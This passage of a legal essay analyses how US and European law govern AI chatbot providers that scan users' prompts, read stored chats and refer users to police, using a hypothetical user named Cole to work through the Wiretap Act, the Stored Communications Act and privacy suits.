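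In *Johnson*, good faith covered a search made without a warrant on a magistrate judge's advice. After the detective had opened the first videos, a prosecutor told him to apply for a warrant. His application left out what he had seen. The magistrate judge agreed that there was probable cause but refused to sign because he thought the police needed no warrant. The detective then opened everything. Pan held that he could rely on the judge's advice as he could have relied on a warrant issued by mistake, and that the advice gave him authority independent of his first look.

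Police who open unread prompts would have less precedent to rely on. Officers in the hash-matching cases could cite appeals courts that had approved what they did, but no appeals court appears to have approved opening a private conversation because a classifier flagged it. Courts don't always apply the exception even to hash matches. The federal judge in Wisconsin who faulted the warrant application also refused to apply it. A few months later, in a case about Snapchat, Wisconsin's supreme court held that police had stayed within the company's private search, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *In eagerly-awaited decision, SCOW holds that police did not exceed scope* (2026). The outcome for an officer in Wisconsin may therefore depend on whether the case goes to state or federal court.

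Lexipol, a company that trains police, tells officers that it is wisest to get a warrant before viewing a file that a computer program has identified as contraband. Getting one should take Cole's detective little effort, at least for the warehouse chats, because he can show a judge the employee's excerpts as well as the flag.

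## What limits a company that scans its users' prompts

When the Supreme Court refused to apply the Fourth Amendment to the people who took J. C. McDowell's papers, it noted that he could still sue them. Cole may also be able to sue his provider. Its scan wasn't a Fourth Amendment search, but it may have broken a statute, a contract or a promise.

Congress has passed no general law on scanning prompts. The federal communications statutes that come closest date from 1968 and 1986, when lawmakers had telephone calls and early email in mind.

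### Scanning prompts as they arrive

*Interception and disclosure of wire, oral, or electronic communications prohibited* (2023), the main section of the Wiretap Act, makes it a crime to intentionally intercept a communication. Offenders face up to five years in prison, and their victims can sue. The Act defines intercepting as acquiring the contents of a communication with a device, and an electronic communication as nearly any transfer of writing or data over a network. A prompt on its way from Cole's phone clearly qualifies. Courts generally apply the Act only to messages acquired in transit, so a company takes more legal risk by running a classifier on each prompt as it arrives than by running one on stored chats overnight.

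Even so, the provider would probably win. A private person may intercept a communication if he is a party to it, or if one of the parties agreed beforehand, unless his purpose is to commit a crime or a tort. The provider would argue that it was a party because Cole sent the prompt to its servers, and that he accepted monitoring when he signed up. Scanning for threats is hard to describe as having a criminal purpose.

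Another exception lets a provider's employees intercept and disclose messages in the normal course of their work, if doing so is "a necessary incident" to running the service or protecting the provider's "rights or property." This fits blocking spam or catching a hacker better than acting on a threat to someone else's warehouse. The provider could argue that it is protecting itself from lawsuits like British Columbia's, but almost anything a company does might prevent a lawsuit, so that reading would leave the word "necessary" with little meaning.

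Cole's lawyer would have a slightly stronger argument if Cole had spoken to the chatbot aloud. Companies that carry voice communications for the public may not monitor them at random, except for mechanical or quality checks, but this rule doesn't protect typed prompts. Even if he had spoken, the provider could claim to be a party to the conversation.

The Act also forbids a public provider to divulge messages in transit, except those addressed to the provider itself. This exception helps the company if a court sees Cole as writing to it and not merely using its tool. Judge Sidney Stein took a similar view in the copyright litigation over ChatGPT logs. According to the National Law Review, he distinguished users from people whose calls had been wiretapped because users "voluntarily submitted their communications" to OpenAI.

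### Reading stored chats and handing them over

The Congressional Research Service traces the Stored Communications Act partly to a worry in the Senate that data held by outside computer operators might have no constitutional protection. Congress responded mainly by limiting who can get the data from the operator, and put few limits on the operator itself.

The Act (U.S. Code, 2018) punishes unauthorized access to stored messages, but it exempts conduct that the service provider has authorized. If Cole's provider tells an employee to read a year of his chats, the employee doesn't break this rule, even if the software flagged nothing.

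However, a provider covered by the Act may not knowingly disclose the contents of stored communications unless one of nine exceptions applies. One exception allows reports to the national child-protection clearinghouse. A referral like Cole's would have to fit one of the four exceptions below.

| Exception | What the Act requires | A case that clearly fits |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Lawful consent of the sender, the recipient or, for some services, the subscriber | A user asks the provider to send his chats to the police |
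| Protection of the service | Disclosure necessarily incident to running the service or protecting the provider's rights or property | A provider reports someone who broke into its servers |
| Inadvertent discovery | The provider obtained the contents inadvertently, and they appear to concern a crime | An engineer repairing a database comes across a confession |
| Emergency | The provider believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay | A user writes that he is holding a hostage |

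The emergency exception fits Cole's case best, because he wrote that he had picked a day. Congress made the exception easier to use in 2002, when it replaced the 2001 requirement of a reasonable belief in an "immediate" danger with a good-faith test and dropped the word "immediate." But the exception covers only communications relating to the emergency, so it would not let the company send the police his chats about the divorce.

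OpenAI's looser referral criteria are harder to fit into the Act's emergency exception. A user who has disclosed no target, means or timing may well be dangerous, but if nobody knows when he might act, it is harder to explain why the police can't wait for a warrant. OpenAI's best answer is that the Act requires only a good-faith belief by the provider. That probably protects most referrals by a company that has carefully reviewed the conversation, but it would be less help to one that forwarded every flag automatically.

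A provider that built a classifier to find threats can't easily claim that it found one inadvertently. The exception for inadvertent discovery also covers only the contents of communications. Cole's name and email address are customer records, and the Act's separate list of exceptions for giving those to the government includes emergencies and consent but not inadvertent discovery. Excerpts without a name would be of little use to the detective.

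Consent again raises the dispute over whether clicking through terms of service counts as agreement. The Act also allows disclosure with the consent of a message's recipient, so if the provider is the recipient of Cole's prompts, it could consent to its own disclosures. The ban would then give chatbot users almost no protection, which is a good reason to read the Act as treating the chatbot as a tool.

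If the referral fits none of the exceptions, Cole can sue, but he can't use the Act to keep the excerpts out of his trial because, as Perkins Coie points out, it has no suppression remedy. *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act* (Pell and Salgado, 2026) proposes adding one and requiring a warrant whenever the government compels a provider to disclose content. The Act currently requires a warrant for messages that a communication service has stored for up to 180 days, but allows a subpoena or court order, with notice to the customer, for older ones. About half of Cole's year of chats is more than 180 days old.

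Congress gets only partial information about emergency disclosures. The Attorney General must report each year how many accounts the Justice Department received data from through these disclosures, but the count excludes referrals to city police departments, like Cole's.

### Whether the Act covers chatbots

All of this assumes that the Act applies to AI providers. Pell and Salgado think it does, because they read it as protecting prompts even without a second party. Pfefferkorn adds that for more than 20 years courts have treated traffic between a browser and a website as electronic communications, even though only a machine answers. She thinks the chatbot's replies are protected too, because the Act defines "contents" as information about a communication's substance or meaning. As evidence of the government's view, she notes that the FBI obtained a warrant for a suspect's prompts to Grok,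 xAI's chatbot.

The Act regulates two kinds of business, and AI providers don't fit neatly into either. One is the electronic communication service, which lets users send or receive messages. The Act bars these services from disclosing messages only while they are in "electronic storage," meaning temporary storage on the way to delivery or storage for backup. Cole's chat history isn't awaiting delivery, and it may be the only copy rather than a backup.

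The other is the remote computing service, which offers the public computer storage or processing, a description that fits a chatbot well. But the ban protects a customer's data only if the company holds it solely to provide storage or processing and has no authority to access it for other services. A provider whose terms let it train new models on Cole's chats may have that wider authority. Those terms, which also weaken his claim to have kept his chats private, might therefore remove the chats from this part of the Act.

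*From Prompt to Production* (Colorado Lawyer, 2026) argues that courts are likely to find AI providers covered by the Stored Communications Act, and compares them with Facebook and MySpace. In *Crispin v. Christian Audigier* (2010), a federal judge in California treated those sites as communication services for unopened messages and as computing services for opened ones. The article also relies on *Frank v. Gaos*, a suit over Google search queries, but that case ended in a settlement, which doesn't establish what the law is.

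The first reported ruling on whether the Act covers ChatGPT went against OpenAI. Survivors of the Tumbler Ridge shooting, victims' families and the British Columbia government are suing the company in California. OpenAI wanted to keep the chat logs of the attacker, Van Rootselaar, sealed, and argued among other things that the Act protected them. On December 3, 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered most of the logs released. The Canadian Press reports that she found OpenAI hadn't shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that she reached the same conclusion about the account Van Rootselaar opened after being banned. One possible reason for that finding is that the Act defines a user as someone the provider has "duly authorized."

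Corley was deciding whether to seal court records, and OpenAI had the burden of justifying secrecy. She didn't hold that chatbots can never fall under the Act, and a judge who hears fuller arguments could find that they do. A user who sues OpenAI over a referral could also quote the company's own argument that the Act covers ChatGPT.

If other judges went further and held that the Act doesn't apply, providers could volunteer chats to the police, an employer or a newspaper without breaking it. Police would also lose a statutory reason to get a warrant, and courts would have to decide the Fourth Amendment question that warrants have so far let them avoid. But being covered by the Act also has a drawback for users. Pervaiz (2026) points out that the same definitions help determine the reach of Section 702, which lets the government make American companies assist in foreign intelligence surveillance.

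### Suits under state law

California's wiretap law is stricter than the federal one because it requires the consent of everyone in a conversation, as *Eavesdropping by Algorithm* explains. But under the section most plaintiffs use, a party can't eavesdrop on its own conversation, according to the law firm Jones Walker. This weakened an early suit described in Knowing Machines' *A.T. v. OpenAI*, in which users accused OpenAI of violating federal and California wiretap laws by collecting what they typed into ChatGPT. Cole would have the same problem because he communicated directly with his provider.

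Someone who types into the help window on a bank's website is better placed to object, because she may think she is writing to the bank while an AI company's model processes every word. Courts disagree about when such a vendor counts as an outsider to the conversation. If it does, and it also scans her message for misuse, she can argue that she never agreed to its monitoring.

Federal judge Eumi Lee recently let a claim of this kind go forward against Otter.ai, which transcribes meetings. Similar claims are pending over ChatGPT and Grok (Dinzeo, *AI changes the conversation around California's wiretap law*, 2026). One plaintiff, Saje Lim, alleges that tracking tools on the ChatGPT website passed users' queries to Meta and Google (ClawBeat, *Humans Are Reading Your ChatGPT Chats, Lawsuit Claims*, 2026). That theory avoids the objection that OpenAI was a party to the conversation, because the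 alleged eavesdroppers are other companies.

Users have also sued over people reading their chats. Law360 reports that two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action in September 2026, claiming that OpenAI had misled them about privacy while "strangers" at outside companies reviewed millions of chats. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026) describes the contractors' program as a way to evaluate models using anonymized conversations, in which OpenAI admits some sensitive details may remain. The program is not meant to catch threats. A user could reasonably accept having chats read for one of these purposes and object to the other, so a court that finds consent should ask what the user consented to.

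### Broken promises

The Federal Trade Commission, the main federal consumer protection agency, can act against companies for "unfair or deceptive" practices, including breaking their privacy promises. In 2023 it accused BetterHelp, an online counseling service, of promising to keep clients' health information private and then sharing it with Facebook and others for advertising. BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million. In September 2025 the agency ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they run companion chatbots and what they do with personal information from the conversations.

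The agency doesn't appear to have brought a case over scanning prompts for misuse, and the big providers have made such a case difficult by announcing that they scan. It would have a stronger case if a provider advertised private chats but had staff read them, or promised to demand warrants but gave officers whatever they asked for. Cole couldn't bring that case himself, because only the agency can enforce its statute, but he might be able to sue under a state consumer law.

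He could also sue for breach of contract. His provider reserved the right to monitor and report, so the referral probably didn't breach the contract. Sending the divorce chats to the detective without a warrant might have, if the provider's policy on government requests is part of the contract. Even then he would have to prove damages, and consumer terms often cap damages and require private arbitration.

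A court order can override a company's promise to delete chats. In May 2025 a magistrate judge in the copyright litigation ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI objected that users expected deleted chats to disappear, but the district judge upheld the order.

A provider's terms may not bind children. In October 2026, a parent of two children in Hawaii, aged 12 and 16, filed a proposed class action arguing that ChatGPT's terms are void for minors under California law. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Sued in Class Action Over Children's ChatGPT Data* (2026) reports that the suit concerns data collection and training. But if the argument succeeds, providers would have trouble treating a teenager's acceptance of the terms as consent to scanning or referral, and would need to rely on other exceptions.

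### How European law treats the scan itself

The European Union regulates private companies directly. Under its General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, a company needs a legal ground to process personal data, and any automated handling counts as processing. The classifier's first pass over Cole's prompts would therefore need a legal ground even if no employee opened them.

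The provider would probably claim a legitimate interest in preventing harm. It would have to weigh that interest against Cole's, collect no more data than it needs and let him object. Scanning his chats about medication would need a further legal ground, because the regulation gives health data extra protection. The regulation also restricts the handling of data about criminal offenses. Regulators can fine a company up to 4 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €20 million, whichever is higher.

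Users must also be told who is collecting their data and why. The EU's top court ruled in 2025 that this duty falls on the company that collects the data, according to *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026). So a provider can't leave the explanation to its contractors.

None of this stops providers from going to the police. The regulation's preamble treats reporting a possible crime to the authorities as a legitimate interest. The Digital Services Act requires companies that host users' content to inform the authorities when they learn of a suspected crime that threatens someone's life or safety, although it isn't settled whether a chatbot counts as hosting. The Act also forbids governments from imposing a general duty to monitor. So if Cole were in Europe, his provider might be required to report him, while in the US reporting is voluntary.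 He would, however, have stronger rights in Europe over the scanning that led to the report.

OpenAI serves most European users through an Irish subsidiary. Irish police need an order authorized by a judge to get user data from the subsidiary, except in emergencies. Agencies elsewhere must normally go through government channels.

### Whether private scanning should worry users less

Cole's provider can only close his account, and he can switch to another provider, whereas a government that read everyone's prompts could arrest people for what it found, and they could not switch to another government. Companies also have some reason to care what users think. Pfefferkorn points to the surge in downloads of Claude after Anthropic resisted the Defense Department over issues that included mass surveillance of Americans.

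Competition has done less for privacy than the surge suggests, because the surge followed a public fight that made the news, and the terms that govern scanning rarely do. Providers differ, but the differences are hard to find. For instance, OpenAI insists on a warrant for content, while Pfefferkorn writes that xAI asks for "appropriate legal process," which could mean only a subpoena. Someone who wants a leading chatbot with no scanning has few options, and switching providers doesn't delete what the old one kept.

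The weak choice matters more because more than a tenth of the world's population uses ChatGPT every week. OpenAI's 200 or so referrals in a quarter come to roughly one for every four million of those users. It is reassuring that so few people are referred to the police, but OpenAI finds them by running software over everyone's conversations, which a police department would struggle to justify.

The strongest argument for worrying less is that companies can't arrest anyone. This holds for the many users who only lose an account, but not once a company calls the police, because an officer can then act on the company's judgment before any judge has reviewed it. The Brazilian farmer spent 54 days in custody after OpenAI's referral. Even a provider that makes no referrals builds up an archive, and Stanford CIS warns that the police will come for it.

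Private scanning still seems less dangerous than government scanning, mainly because the company chooses what to look for. A company that scans for planned shootings has little to gain by also flagging criticism of the president, but a government might. That advantage would shrink if officials began to suggest categories, or if providers expected trouble for ignoring the suggestions. The most important safeguard is therefore a limit on handing user data to the government, such as a firm warrant requirement for anything a provider didn't volunteer and published figures on how many referrals turn out to be wrong. Limits on the scan itself, like Europe's, would mainly help people who lose accounts over harmless conversations.

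### What Cole can expect from each of them

American law lets Cole's provider scan his prompts, read the stored chats and close his account. The provider must keep the promises it made, and if the Stored Communications Act applies, it can tell the police what he wrote only under one of the Act's exceptions.

The detective may read what the provider volunteers, but he should expect to need a warrant for the divorce chats.

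Cole and his wife are also getting divorced, and her lawyer may want the same chats. *Colorado Lawyer* reports that courts have refused to let private litigants subpoena message contents from providers covered by the Act. But the Act doesn't stop her lawyer from requesting the chats from Cole himself. In *Flagg v. City of Detroit* (2008), a federal judge held that litigants must produce messages they have the power to obtain from their provider. A divorce court could therefore order Cole to download his chats and hand over the relevant ones, without a warrant or any suspicion of a crime.
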